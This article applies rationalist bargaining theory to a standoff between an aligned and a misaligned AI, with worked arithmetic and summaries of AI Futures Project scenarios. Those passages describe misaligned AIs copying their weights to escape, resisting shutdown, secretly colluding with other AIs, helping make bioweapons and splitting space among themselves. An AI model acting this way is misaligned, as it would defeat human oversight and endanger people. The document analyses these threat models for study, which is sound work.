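# Rationalist theories of war applied to conflict between human-aligned and misaligned AI systems

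## The two sides and the puzzle of costly war

Rationalist theories of war explain how parties that weigh the losses and risks of fighting can still go to war. Political scientists developed them for conflicts between states. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have since applied them to conflicts in which one or both sides are AI systems, usually starting from the version in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

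Two AI systems are in a standoff. The aligned AI tries to do what the people it acts for want. The misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that people would not endorse. Each can seriously harm the other. Both want the same computing hardware and territory on Earth, and in the long run the same matter and energy in space.

These definitions don't require either side to be hostile. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* repeats the standard argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, autonomy and resources, so even an AI with very strange goals will tend to want these things, as people do. The aligned AI wants those resources too, on behalf of its principals, the people it acts for. The stakes can also be smaller than a share of the universe. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives as examples the allocation of computing power, legal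 settlements, payment for an AI's labour or for its promise not to sabotage safety work, and the document that specifies how a jointly trained successor should behave.

### How the standoff could arise

Several developers might reach the frontier of AI at about the same time. Because models learn their goals indirectly, through training, systems from different companies may end up with different goals. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario with commentary, argues that having more companies raises both the chance that at least one system is aligned and the chance that at least one is misaligned.

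Rival states could bring about the same situation, each using a system it built or stole. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war between governments before one of them obtains superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A standoff between AIs could therefore coincide with one between states. The situation could also arise if a model escapes. A company might discover that its model is misaligned and order a shutdown, but only after the model has copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to machines elsewhere. The company or its government could then use another model that it trusts to deal with the escaped one.

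Bargaining theory applies only while neither side can easily defeat the other. Goldstein therefore restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a much weaker AI poses little risk and a vastly stronger one would have no need to negotiate. However, his analysis sets AIs against humanity. If humanity had an aligned AI on its side, rough parity could last to higher levels of AI ability, because AI progress would strengthen both sides, though not necessarily at the same rate.

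The two sides may have different strengths. According to the AI Futures Project, the aligned AI benefits from human support, which brings computing power, and from the fact that its claims to be aligned are true. The misaligned AI can break laws, act without asking anyone and concentrate on fields where attack is easier than defence. In Goldstein's analysis, either side can be a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents, or a coalition of different systems under some agreement.

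METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that agents used inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves but could not keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, still sees a risk that an out-of-control swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

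### Why rational parties should not fight

Fearon's puzzle is that wars recur although both sides lose something by fighting. If both sides can foresee the likely result, they could agree to it in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. He illustrates this with two players who can split $100 by agreement, though either can choose to fight instead. A fight costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The same reasoning applies to dividing data centres or star systems.

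The puzzle is easy to solve if people are irrational, or if leaders start wars in which soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thinks the second explanation is very important in practice, but he sets both aside to find out whether war could happen without them.

He also rejects several explanations that sound rational and come to mind easily for AIs. One is anarchy, the lack of any authority above the parties. No court or police force has authority over two very powerful AIs, which explains why they could fight but not why they would choose an option that harms them both. Another is that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses. Both players in the $100 example expect this, and both should still prefer to split the money.

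A shift in power between the two sides does not by itself explain war. A misaligned AI that expects an aligned rival to overtake it has a motive to attack early. But the rival wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has a motive to offer concessions, now and later, that make attacking not worthwhile. On Fearon's view, an explanation of war has to identify what prevents that deal.

Fearon accepts three explanations for why rational parties might fight a costly war. First, the parties may have private information about their strength, costs or aims, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A side that exaggerates its strength gets a better deal if the other believes it, so the other has good reason to doubt what it says. Second, the parties may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but at least one would later want to break it and cannot bind itself. Third,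 the stake may be indivisible, meaning that the parties cannot share it without losing most of its value to them.

Fearon considers indivisibility a coherent but minor explanation for war, because most disputes cover several issues and the parties can usually add payments or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is better understood as a commitment problem.

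### What "rational" means

In this theory, a rational party maximises expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a number for how much it values that outcome. For every action it could take, it multiplies each outcome's number by how likely it thinks that outcome is, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. The definition doesn't restrict what a party values, so it can fit both an AI that cares only about human welfare and one that would sacrifice every human life for a slightly larger data centre. A rational party keeps the peace only when war has a lower expected utility than the alternatives.

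Fearon's own standard is stricter. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational parties with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win. If two military analysts study identical evidence and disagree, he attributes the disagreement to the limits of their reasoning. He classifies a war caused by such a disagreement as a product of "bounded rationality", which is outside his theory.

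It is unclear whether advanced AIs would meet either standard. Goldstein points out that a goal which matches the designer's intent in training may generalise badly in new surroundings, and a system whose aims shift with its surroundings may not maximise any one thing. He also expects AIs and humans to analyse information in very different ways, so they might disagree about the likely winner even after sharing everything they know. Fearon's theory also concerns unitary actors, each with a single will, and an aligned AI that must ask its principals for permission is only part of such an actor. Mistakes can also cause conflicts, so the theory is most useful here as a baseline for identifying the conflicts that would remain if neither side made any.

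### The longer list for AIs

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni extended Fearon's list to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human capabilities or better. Their list covers costly conflict, meaning a fight that leaves every party worse off than some available agreement would have. They believe the list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases.

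The case for completeness begins with parties that know everything relevant about each other. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if each party's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In some games, every equilibrium is bad for everyone. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners would both like a binding contract to stay silent, but without such a contract, each does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent.

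Clifton relies on a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues about how players can escape such games. If the players can draw lots together and make conditional commitments, any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can hold as an equilibrium. A conditional commitment is a binding policy whose action depends on what the other side has bound itself to do. So if fully informed parties have no peaceful equilibrium, either they cannot commit, or only a lottery could settle who gets the stake and they cannot hold one. Without full information, a third possible cause is private information that a party cannot disclose or has no incentive to disclose. These three causes match Fearon's three explanations.

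Clifton mainly adds that the parties may fail to reach a peaceful equilibrium even when one exists. His definition of rationality requires a party to do what is best given its beliefs, which can be wrong about what the other side will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who thinks the other is likely enough to swerve does best to keep going, and if both drivers think this, they crash.

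The central example of costly conflict between AIs is a pair of incompatible commitments, where each AI binds itself to a demand and the two demands add up to more than there is to divide. Each AI may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. Being better at making credible promises does not remove this danger, because the problem arises when both demands are fully credible.

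Clifton gives little weight to the two other entries on the full list. Parties could settle into an equilibrium that is worse for both than another available one, or a party could refuse every cooperative strategy because it fears an opponent that punishes cooperators.

The argument that the list of causes is complete is informal, and it holds only for parties that maximise expected utility. It also does not give the probability that these causes will lead to war. Two AIs could be exposed to every cause on the list and still reach a settlement.

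All of these causes presuppose that both parties lose by fighting, but some preferences would make that false. A purely spiteful AI would act to minimise whatever its rival values, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. Clifton thinks such extremes unlikely, but milder forms, which he calls conflict-prone preferences, also reduce the set of agreements that a party prefers to fighting. A mildly spiteful AI loses less by fighting because its rival's losses partly offset its own. An AI with a taste for risk may prefer a gamble on getting everything to a guaranteed half.

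Fearon leaves risk-loving leaders out of his model because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. This observation about human rulers gives little reason to expect the same of a system whose preferences come from training. Clifton warns that if developers select systems for doing better than their opponents rather than for doing well in absolute terms, the selection could favour spite, as evolution sometimes does.

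### Whose costs count

A conflict that is costly to people may not be costly to the AIs that fight it, and Clifton treats the two as separate questions. An aligned AI counts human deaths as losses to the extent that its developers succeeded in aligning it, while a misaligned AI counts them only where they hinder its goals. A misaligned AI is thus an extreme case of the leader Fearon set aside, who gains from war while others bear the costs.

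Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what the winner stands to gain, so the same damage matters less when more is at stake. A misaligned AI that wants other galaxies and doesn't care about human life could consider the destruction of every city on Earth a small loss.

Peace between AIs can also harm people, because the AIs may make an agreement that suits them both but disregards people whom neither represents. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs avoid a war by agreement, and humanity permanently loses three-quarters of space.

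Fearon's puzzle still applies even though the two sides count different things as costs. A misaligned AI that goes to war risks its hardware and possibly its existence, so if it values these at all, it has something to gain from a settlement. The more it has to lose by fighting, the more the aligned AI can ask for in return for peace.

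## Which settlements both sides would prefer to fighting

How much each side can demand depends on its chance of winning and on how much a war would harm both sides. Fearon uses these quantities in a simple model to derive the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.

### Deriving the range

In this model, the prize is everything in dispute, and it has a value of 1. In a settlement, the aligned AI gets a share x and the misaligned AI gets the rest, 1 − x. In a war, the aligned AI wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise the misaligned AI wins it. War also causes losses of a for the aligned AI and b for the misaligned AI, both greater than zero and measured in the same units as the prize.

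Suppose for now that both sides are risk-neutral. A risk-neutral party values half the prize exactly half as much as all of it, so it doesn't care whether it gets half for certain or an even chance of everything. Each side's outside option, meaning what it expects to get without an agreement, is then easy to calculate:

- For the aligned AI, war is worth p − a.
- For the misaligned AI, war is worth 1 − p − b.

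The aligned AI prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, is greater than p − a. The misaligned AI prefers a settlement if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently, if x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever x is between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

If the aligned AI has a 70% chance of winning (p = 0.7), and war costs it a = 0.1 and the misaligned AI b = 0.05, then war is worth 0.60 to the aligned AI and 0.25 to the misaligned AI. These add up to 0.85, while the prize is worth 1, so war would destroy 0.15. Any settlement that gives the aligned AI between 0.60 and 0.75 avoids that loss and leaves both sides better off than fighting.

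The two sides disagree about which settlement in the range is best. Near 0.60, almost all of the benefit of avoiding a fight goes to the misaligned AI, and near 0.75 almost all of it goes to the aligned AI. How they might settle on one point, and how threats affect the choice, is a separate problem. The range shows only that a deal is possible, and the two sides may never find one. A deal also need not be fair, because the calculation ignores who deserves what and a side can improve its terms by becoming better at fighting.

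*Agenda*, a proposal for research on trading with partially misaligned AIs, gives two reasons people might share resources with such a system. They might care about its wellbeing, perhaps because it is conscious, and would then share even if they had total control. Or they might share because it has the power to resist. The two reasons lead to different ideas of a fair deal. The bargaining range reflects only the balance of power, unless the aligned AI's principals care enough about the other side to accept a smaller share.

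### What moves the range

In the lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, p can also mean the share of the prize that a side would hold after the war. The arithmetic is the same for risk-neutral parties, so the model also covers wars that end with each side controlling some territory.

Because a and b are measured relative to the prize, they would fall to 0.01 and 0.005 if the same two AIs fought the same war over a prize ten times as valuable. The range would run only from 0.69 to 0.705. Peace would still save the same absolute amount, but if each side rated its own chances two percentage points higher than its rival did, no deal would look better than war to both. AIs that bargain over space could face a range this narrow.

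War can also damage the prize, for example when the two sides fight over data centres. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes what remains. The aligned AI then expects p(1 − d) from war and the misaligned AI expects (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.7 and d = 0.15, these come to 0.595 and 0.255, so both sides prefer a settlement that gives the aligned AI between 0.595 and 0.745. (Goldstein prints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the misaligned AI's minimum share, so the upper end should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).) The range is about as wide as before, but the stronger side now bears more of the expected loss because it is more likely to own the damaged prize.

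The initial division doesn't have to be equal or reflect each side's strength. Suppose the aligned AI and its principals currently control 90% of the computing hardware in dispute, with the same odds and costs as in the first example. The misaligned AI holds 0.10 of the total but expects 0.25 from war, so it prefers war to leaving things as they are. If the aligned AI hands over slightly more than 0.15 of the total, however, both sides do better by keeping the peace. The misaligned AI then holds slightly more than 0.25, and the aligned AI keeps almost 0.75, compared with the 0.60 it expects from fighting.

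### Risk and diminishing returns

Most people value additional resources less as they gain more, because the first resources buy food, shelter and safety. These diminishing returns usually make people risk-averse, so they prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to a 50% chance of getting them all.

Suppose the aligned AI's principals value a share of the prize at its square root, so a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to them as all of it. A 0.7 chance of winning everything is then worth 0.7 to them, and so is a certain share of 0.49. Even if they would lose nothing by fighting, they would accept any share above 0.49, although their chance of winning is 0.7. If fighting also causes them losses worth 0.1, the value of war falls to 0.6 and the smallest share they would accept falls to 0.36.

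Fearon's proof that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to war works for any party with diminishing returns. Suppose getting everything is worth 1 to such a party and getting nothing is worth 0. A share of 0.7 is then worth at least 0.7, while a war with a 0.7 chance of victory is worth only 0.7 minus the losses from fighting. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) use the same reasoning to show that both sides prefer a split in proportion to their chances of winning, here 0.7 to 0.3, to war. If those chances are common knowledge and attacking first brings no advantage, this split doesn't need a binding treaty, because each side would rather keep its share than fight.

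Risk aversion makes peace easier to reach, but not on better terms for the risk-averse side. Every settlement that the square-root values add to the range gives people less than 0.60. A misaligned AI that knows how much people fear losing everything could hold out for one of these settlements.

Misaligned AIs may be cautious too. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) proposes that how likely an AI is to be aggressive depends mainly on how it values cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure. In a separate conference abstract, Shulman argues that an AI that is very unsure whether it would win a conflict would be risk-averse about resources under a wide variety of goals, with only a narrow class of exceptions.

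Shulman's 2010 paper also suggests that, if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, developers could reduce the danger by building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. Suppose a misaligned AI has no use for more than 1% of the prize. War gives it a 0.3 chance of complete satisfaction, which it values at 1, but fighting loses it 0.05, so war is worth 0.25 to it. If it values each part of that 1% equally, a quarter of 1% of the prize would be worth as much to it as war. The aligned AI could give it the full 1%, which is everything it wants, and keep the other 99%.

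An AI that likes risk has the opposite effect. Suppose the misaligned AI values a share at its square, so half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. War is still worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 to it, but it now needs a share of 0.50 for a settlement to be worth as much. A risk-neutral aligned AI needs 0.60. The two minimums add up to 1.10, so no division satisfies both.

The table gives the aligned AI's share under different combinations of values, with the same odds and war costs throughout.

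| Aligned side | Misaligned AI | Least the aligned side accepts | Most the misaligned AI would let it have | Is there a range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Square root | Risk-neutral | 0.36 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Square root | Square root | 0.36 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Risk-neutral | Square | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Square root | Square | 0.36 | 0.50 | Yes |

In the last row, people's caution offsets the misaligned AI's taste for risk, so a settlement is possible again. But people get at most half of the prize, even though their side would probably win a war.

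An AI could also act as if it liked risk because its goal has a threshold. If its project needs half of all computing hardware, a guaranteed quarter is useless to it, so it may prefer a small chance of getting everything.

Greater damage from war could restore the range even then. The risk-loving AI in the example would accept 0.40, the most the risk-neutral aligned AI would give up to avoid war, if the damage to it from fighting were at least 0.14 instead of 0.05. A lottery would work without any increase in damage. If the two sides drew lots for the whole prize with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, each would face the same gamble as in war, but without the destruction. The difficulty is getting the loser to honour the result.

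### Trading Earth for space

In the bargaining described so far, anything one side gains is a loss to the other. That changes if the two sides want different things. Most people care a great deal about Earth, whereas a misaligned AI that wants as much matter and energy as possible would find far more of both beyond it.

Suppose that the aligned AI's principals place 0.8 of the total value on Earth and 0.2 on space, while the misaligned AI places 0.1 on Earth and 0.9 on space. If the principals get 70% of both Earth and space and the misaligned AI gets 30%, their shares are worth 0.7 and 0.3 by their own measures. If the principals instead get all of Earth and half of space, they get 0.9 and the misaligned AI gets 0.45. Both sides do better with the same total resources.

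Trade also widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. With a single prize, the aligned AI could get at most 0.75 before its rival preferred war. With trade, its side could keep Earth and about 72% of space, worth 0.94 to people, and the misaligned AI would still get the 0.25 it expects from fighting. Trade can even make a settlement possible with the risk-loving AI from the previous example. If people keep Earth and the AI gets all of space, the AI's share is worth 0.9 by its own measure. Squaring that gives 0.81, compared with the 0.25 that war is worth to it, and people get 0.8 instead of the 0.60 they expect from war.

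States have combined different goods in this way to avoid wars. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, Carthage gave Rome both Sardinia and 1,200 talents of money in 238 BC.

In some trades, one side gives up almost nothing. *Agenda* describes an AI that enjoys swearing at users, which its developers don't want. The developers could let it write rude blog posts for readers who opt in, and in return it would report when this tendency appeared elsewhere. Even an AI whose only goal is to torture puppies might accept simulated puppies that feel nothing. These examples are deliberately absurd, but they show that two parties with very different goals aren't always complete opponents.

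A misaligned AI might not give up Earth so easily, because its expansion into space would probably begin there, where the factories, power plants and launch sites are. Because the universe is expanding, every delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Earth could therefore be worth much more to the AI in the first years than its size suggests, and those are also the years when people need Earth most. A settlement might have to give the AI some industrial sites on Earth for a limited time. Even if the AI agreed to leave Earth to people, owning most of space would make it much stronger than them, and they would then have to rely on its promise to leave them alone.

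### When one side is almost certain to win

Both ends of the range move with the odds of winning. *Agenda* describes a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and offers to take 20% of the resources instead. The developers then reveal defences it hadn't known about, which show that its real chance is 5%, and the terms shift in the developers' favour. With the war costs from the earlier example, people's share could lie between 0.70 and 0.85 before this discovery and between 0.85 and 1 after it. At the top of the new range, the AI would accept getting no resources, because its chance of winning is worth no more to it than the cost of fighting.

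Better security and alignment methods therefore reduce how much people must concede in a deal, as well as making an attack less likely to succeed. *Agenda* describes this as one of the rare mechanisms that give AI companies a direct economic incentive to behave responsibly.

The odds can also shift in the misaligned AI's favor. Goldstein argues that the costs of conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly strong, and he compares the extreme case to people stepping on anthills. In the model, people can get at most p + b, where p is their chance of winning and b is the misaligned AI's cost of defeating them. If both are close to zero, people can get almost nothing.

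*Agenda* gives the example of an AI that puts its chance of success at 99.9%. The AI offers people a small share of the reachable universe, 0.1% in one version of the example and 0.05% in another, if they let it take over without a fight. Even the 0.1% offer leaves the AI better off than fighting if fighting has any downside for it besides the risk of losing.

People also have reason to accept the AI's offer of 0.05%. They have a 0.1% chance of winning everything, so a risk-neutral party in their position would accept if the damage it suffered in war were worth more than 0.05% of the prize. If people's utility is the square root of their share, that chance is worth no more to them than a guaranteed millionth of the prize, even if war did them no damage, and the AI is offering 500 times that.

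The settlement is inside the bargaining range, but it is still a disaster for humanity, which loses 99.95% of what it could have reached. *Agenda* accepts this, and says that if such a deal is fair, people have already failed catastrophically at alignment. Bargaining at that stage can save only a little of what they have lost.

If people's small share includes the whole Earth, everyone alive could go on living there. If the AI instead gives people 0.05% of each kind of resource, they get about 75,000 square kilometres of the Earth's land, slightly less than the area of the Czech Republic, and most of them would starve before they could use anything in space.

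An AI in such a strong position is unlikely to bother making an offer. Stastny and colleagues (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, expect that AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want a deal in which developers pay them to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. They think deals are more promising with AIs that already conspire against people but have no reasonable chance of winning, because those AIs have few good alternatives.

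The arithmetic supports their doubt. An AI that gives up 0.05% of the prize to avoid a 0.1% risk of defeat gains only 0.05% of the prize, plus whatever the war would have cost it. If its war costs were negligible and it thought negotiating would raise people's chance of defeating it by even 0.1 percentage points, it would do better to attack. A settlement is therefore least dependable when the AI is almost certain to win, which is also when people most need one.

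### Spite and unforgivingness

Clifton describes other conflict-prone preferences besides a taste for risk. Mild spite, for example, also narrows the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, by an amount we can calculate from the model.

Suppose that the misaligned AI values an outcome at its own share minus half of the aligned AI's share, and that both are risk-neutral. If they fight, it expects 0.25 for itself and 0.60 for its rival, so war is worth 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 to it. A settlement that gives the aligned AI 0.70 is worth the same, 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05. The misaligned AI would therefore let its rival have at most 0.70, compared with 0.75 without spite. If it cared as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains, the limit would fall to 0.675. Stronger spite moves the limit closer to 0.60, the least the aligned AI would accept rather than fight. If the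 misaligned AI cared only about its rival's losses, no settlement would leave both sides better off than war.

Spite on both sides is much more dangerous. If the aligned AI also subtracted half of its rival's result from its own, it would insist on at least 0.65, and the range would shrink to between 0.65 and 0.70, a third of its original width. If each side cared as much about hurting the other as about helping itself, the range would disappear.

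An unforgiving AI, by contrast, accepts only its favourite settlement, however much it would lose by fighting. If it insists on half of the prize, the aligned AI in the example will fight, because the remaining half is less than the 0.60 it expects from war. If it insists on 0.35, the aligned AI can accept the remaining 0.65, but no other compromise is possible. Clifton points out that two unforgiving AIs with different favourites would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit to anything.

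Baliga and Sjöström cite Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can similarly leave the two sides in a human conflict with no middle ground that both would accept. Rationalist theory then has no puzzle to explain, because there is no peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

An aligned AI could acquire such preferences by learning from people. Clifton warns that a system might copy a bias that makes people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. The risk is greatest when several parties interact, because the system then has to infer both what a person wants and what that person believes about the others. If it mistook its principals' anger for a lasting wish to see the other side suffer, it could reject a settlement they would have accepted.

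Clifton suggests that developers find and remove training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences, if this doesn't make their systems less competitive. He also suggests testing systems with inputs designed to provoke aggressive behaviour, and examining their internal workings for signs of it. Developers can do this for the AI that acts for them, but they may lack this access to a misaligned AI that has escaped or that a rival built.

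## Two scenarios in which the AIs divide space

The two fullest published accounts of a settlement between an aligned and a misaligned AI are fiction, written as forecasts by people at the AI Futures Project. In both, the AIs negotiate in secret, the aligned side keeps Earth, and the AIs build a new AI to enforce the deal. The aligned AI's side is stronger in both stories, but it gets most of space in the first and only a quarter in the second.

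### The stronger side takes most of space

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop into superintelligence. The story splits in late 2027, when OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds evidence that its best model is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and misaligned AIs take over. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts the model down and returns to weaker models whose written reasoning people can follow. With these models' help, researchers find training methods that work, and by April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is aligned and far more intelligent than any human. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, chooses a quick alignment method that fails, so its model, DeepCent-2, only pretends to serve China.

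By then the two countries are close to war. OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's computing power, and Chinese leaders have considered fighting if they cannot get a mutual slowdown. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. They agree on nothing, because neither government wants to seem to be giving in or is convinced that technical checks would catch the other cheating. Both countries then start mass-producing robots, many of them for war.

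In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned, but in a form it could deny if China found out, perhaps by putting hints in its public writing that only Safer-4 would understand. It wants to accumulate computing power and work on research problems forever, gradually colonising the stars for resources, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. Safer-4 replies that it intends to help its principals fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies.

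Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no percentages, saying only that the AIs reach the exact allocation by something more like a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. A split in proportion to each side's chance of winning would fit this description.

DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. It even agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of the resources. Both AIs gain from this, as they do from trading Earth for space, because the American side values control of China and DeepCent-2 doesn't. The Chinese leadership loses power and has no part in the negotiation. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its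 attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries then join a world government under American control.

### The stronger side accepts a quarter

The later scenario from the AI Futures Project changes two main assumptions. Several American companies are close to the lead, and the misaligned American model resists being shut down. This model, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and then allies with DeepCent's misaligned model, which becomes Deep-2. After the American and Chinese governments both stop running Agent-4, it spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it. The aligned AI, Elara-3, belongs to a rival American company, and the President transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to that company.

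By late November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control or have secretly compromised weapons in many countries, and Agent-4 has helped terrorist groups start making engineered viruses. The two AIs still put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. Waiting would weaken their position, because the United States is using its computing power to make Elara-3 far more capable than they are.

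Agent-4 and Deep-2 therefore push for a crisis. In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with a swarm of drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two AIs conclude that they probably can't provoke a war large enough to cripple people's defences, and they offer Elara-3 a deal.

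Under the deal, Elara-3 can do as it sees fit with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is much more powerful than any government that hosts Agent-4. The two misaligned AIs divide their combined 75% according to power, but that total is much larger than their power would suggest, since they would probably lose a war.

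The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why Elara-3 accepts. It wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war, and it is risk-averse, like the people it represents. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. Survival alone is worth little to them, because the United States would eventually outcompete them and make them irrelevant. They also value control of whole galaxies so highly that they would risk annihilation for it.

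### Testing the 25% share

The scenario has enough numbers for a rough test of these reasons. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10% chance of winning, Elara-3's side has at most a 90% chance. Assuming for now that only space matters and that war does no damage, Elara-3's side should accept 25% of space only if it values that guaranteed share at least as much as a 90% chance of getting all of space.

Suppose people value a share x of space at x^k, so that all of space is worth 1. Risk-neutral people have k = 1, and the people in the earlier square-root examples have k = 0.5. Accepting a quarter of space requires 0.25^k to be at least 0.9, so k can be at most ln 0.9 / ln 0.25, or about 0.076. People with k = 0.076 are extremely risk-averse and would value a millionth of space about 35% as much as all of it. People with k = 0.5 would refuse any share below 81%.

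Risk aversion alone is therefore a poor explanation. Expected damage from war must explain much of the deal's appeal, unless people care far more about Earth than about space. A side that loses the war presumably loses Earth too, whereas the deal protects it. The table shows how much damage, as a fraction of the value of winning everything, would make the deal as good as fighting.

| What people value | Value of the deal to them | War damage needed |
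|---|---|---|
| Space only, risk-neutral | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Space only, square root | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Space only, power of 0.076 | 0.90 | None |
| Earth 50%, space 50%, risk-neutral | 0.625 | 0.275 |
| Earth 80%, space 20%, risk-neutral | 0.85 | 0.05 |

War could easily do this much damage in the scenario, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 threaten to use conventional and biological weapons and governments are already making nuclear threats. The 10% is also only the AIs' chance of taking over. In many of the remaining cases, people would stay in control, but a large part of the population would have died.

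It is harder to explain why Elara-3 doesn't get a larger share. Risk-neutral AIs with a 10% chance of winning should accept anything above about 10% of space, or even less once they count their own losses from fighting. Elara-3 could have offered them 20%, twice what they expected from war, and kept 80% for people. The AIs' odds of winning may have changed between November and December, but they should have worsened, because the United States regained the technical lead in that time.

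A demand for 75% can succeed only if Elara-3 believes that its rivals would rather fight than take less. Elara-3 tells the White House that Agent-4 and Deep-2 lack the fear of retaliation that restrains human leaders. That makes it more plausible that they would fight if they got nothing, but an AI without fear still does better with 20% of space than with a 10% chance of getting all of it. The 25% share is inside the bargaining range on plausible assumptions, but so are many divisions that would be much better for people.

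### Consensus-1 and the new chips

The AIs in both stories need a way to hold each other to the deal. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other at all, so they jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1. Its overriding goal is to enforce their treaty, despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The United States and China then replace their old chips with the new ones, officially to enforce a public peace treaty that the AIs wrote as cover for their own agreement.

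The two countries replace their chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by stopping partway. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' example, a country that breaks the treaty when 30% of the replacement is complete has to fight both the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1 and all of its rival's infrastructure. Once most of a country's chips run Consensus-1, its own systems will search for the rest, so the inspectors don't need to find every hidden data centre.

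This protection is weakest at the start. If a country broke the treaty when only 2% of its chips had been replaced, it would meet little resistance at home. The AIs can reduce the problem by replacing the most important chips first, so that a country would have a lot to lose by cheating fairly early in the process.

The plan also requires knowing how to give a superintelligence a goal it will reliably keep. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this is impossible today but would be easy once people had solved alignment for superintelligence, because a method that can align an AI to a company's rules could also align it to a treaty. In the later scenario, the AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1.

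Replacing the chips takes several months in *AI 2027*, where robot factories are already running when the AIs make their deal. In the later story, this industrial expansion has hardly begun, so making enough chips takes nearly a year. During that year, Elara-3 could become superintelligent and easily defeat its rivals, or the rivals could obtain decisive weapons.

The parties therefore start with cruder measures that inspectors can check in person. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes training new models impossible. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared computing power and hope they have kept it below 5% of the total. The United States also uses mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its stock of biological weapons.

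An appendix to *AI 2027* explains that a shutdown is attractive because it is the easiest measure to verify. Inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. A secret cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast, which might be tolerable for a few months. Over a longer period, the country that was better at smuggling and spying would gain the advantage.

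The shutdown disrupts the economy, and some people fear a complete collapse. AI companies ration access and temporarily withdraw their most expensive models. They can keep serving customers only because outside users accounted for 13% of AI computing power before the treaty. Later, technicians fit large data centres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody is training a model, and the companies can reconnect their chips. The first new chips arrive in spring 2028. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI development.

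The simple bargaining model assumes that keeping the peace harms neither side, but this settlement subjects people to a year of economic disruption and intrusive surveillance. These losses make the deal less attractive, as war damage does for fighting. If enforcement harmed the two sides combined as much as a war would, no settlement would leave both better off. The AI Futures Project adds that the interim measures work in the story only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.

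### How much the scenarios can support

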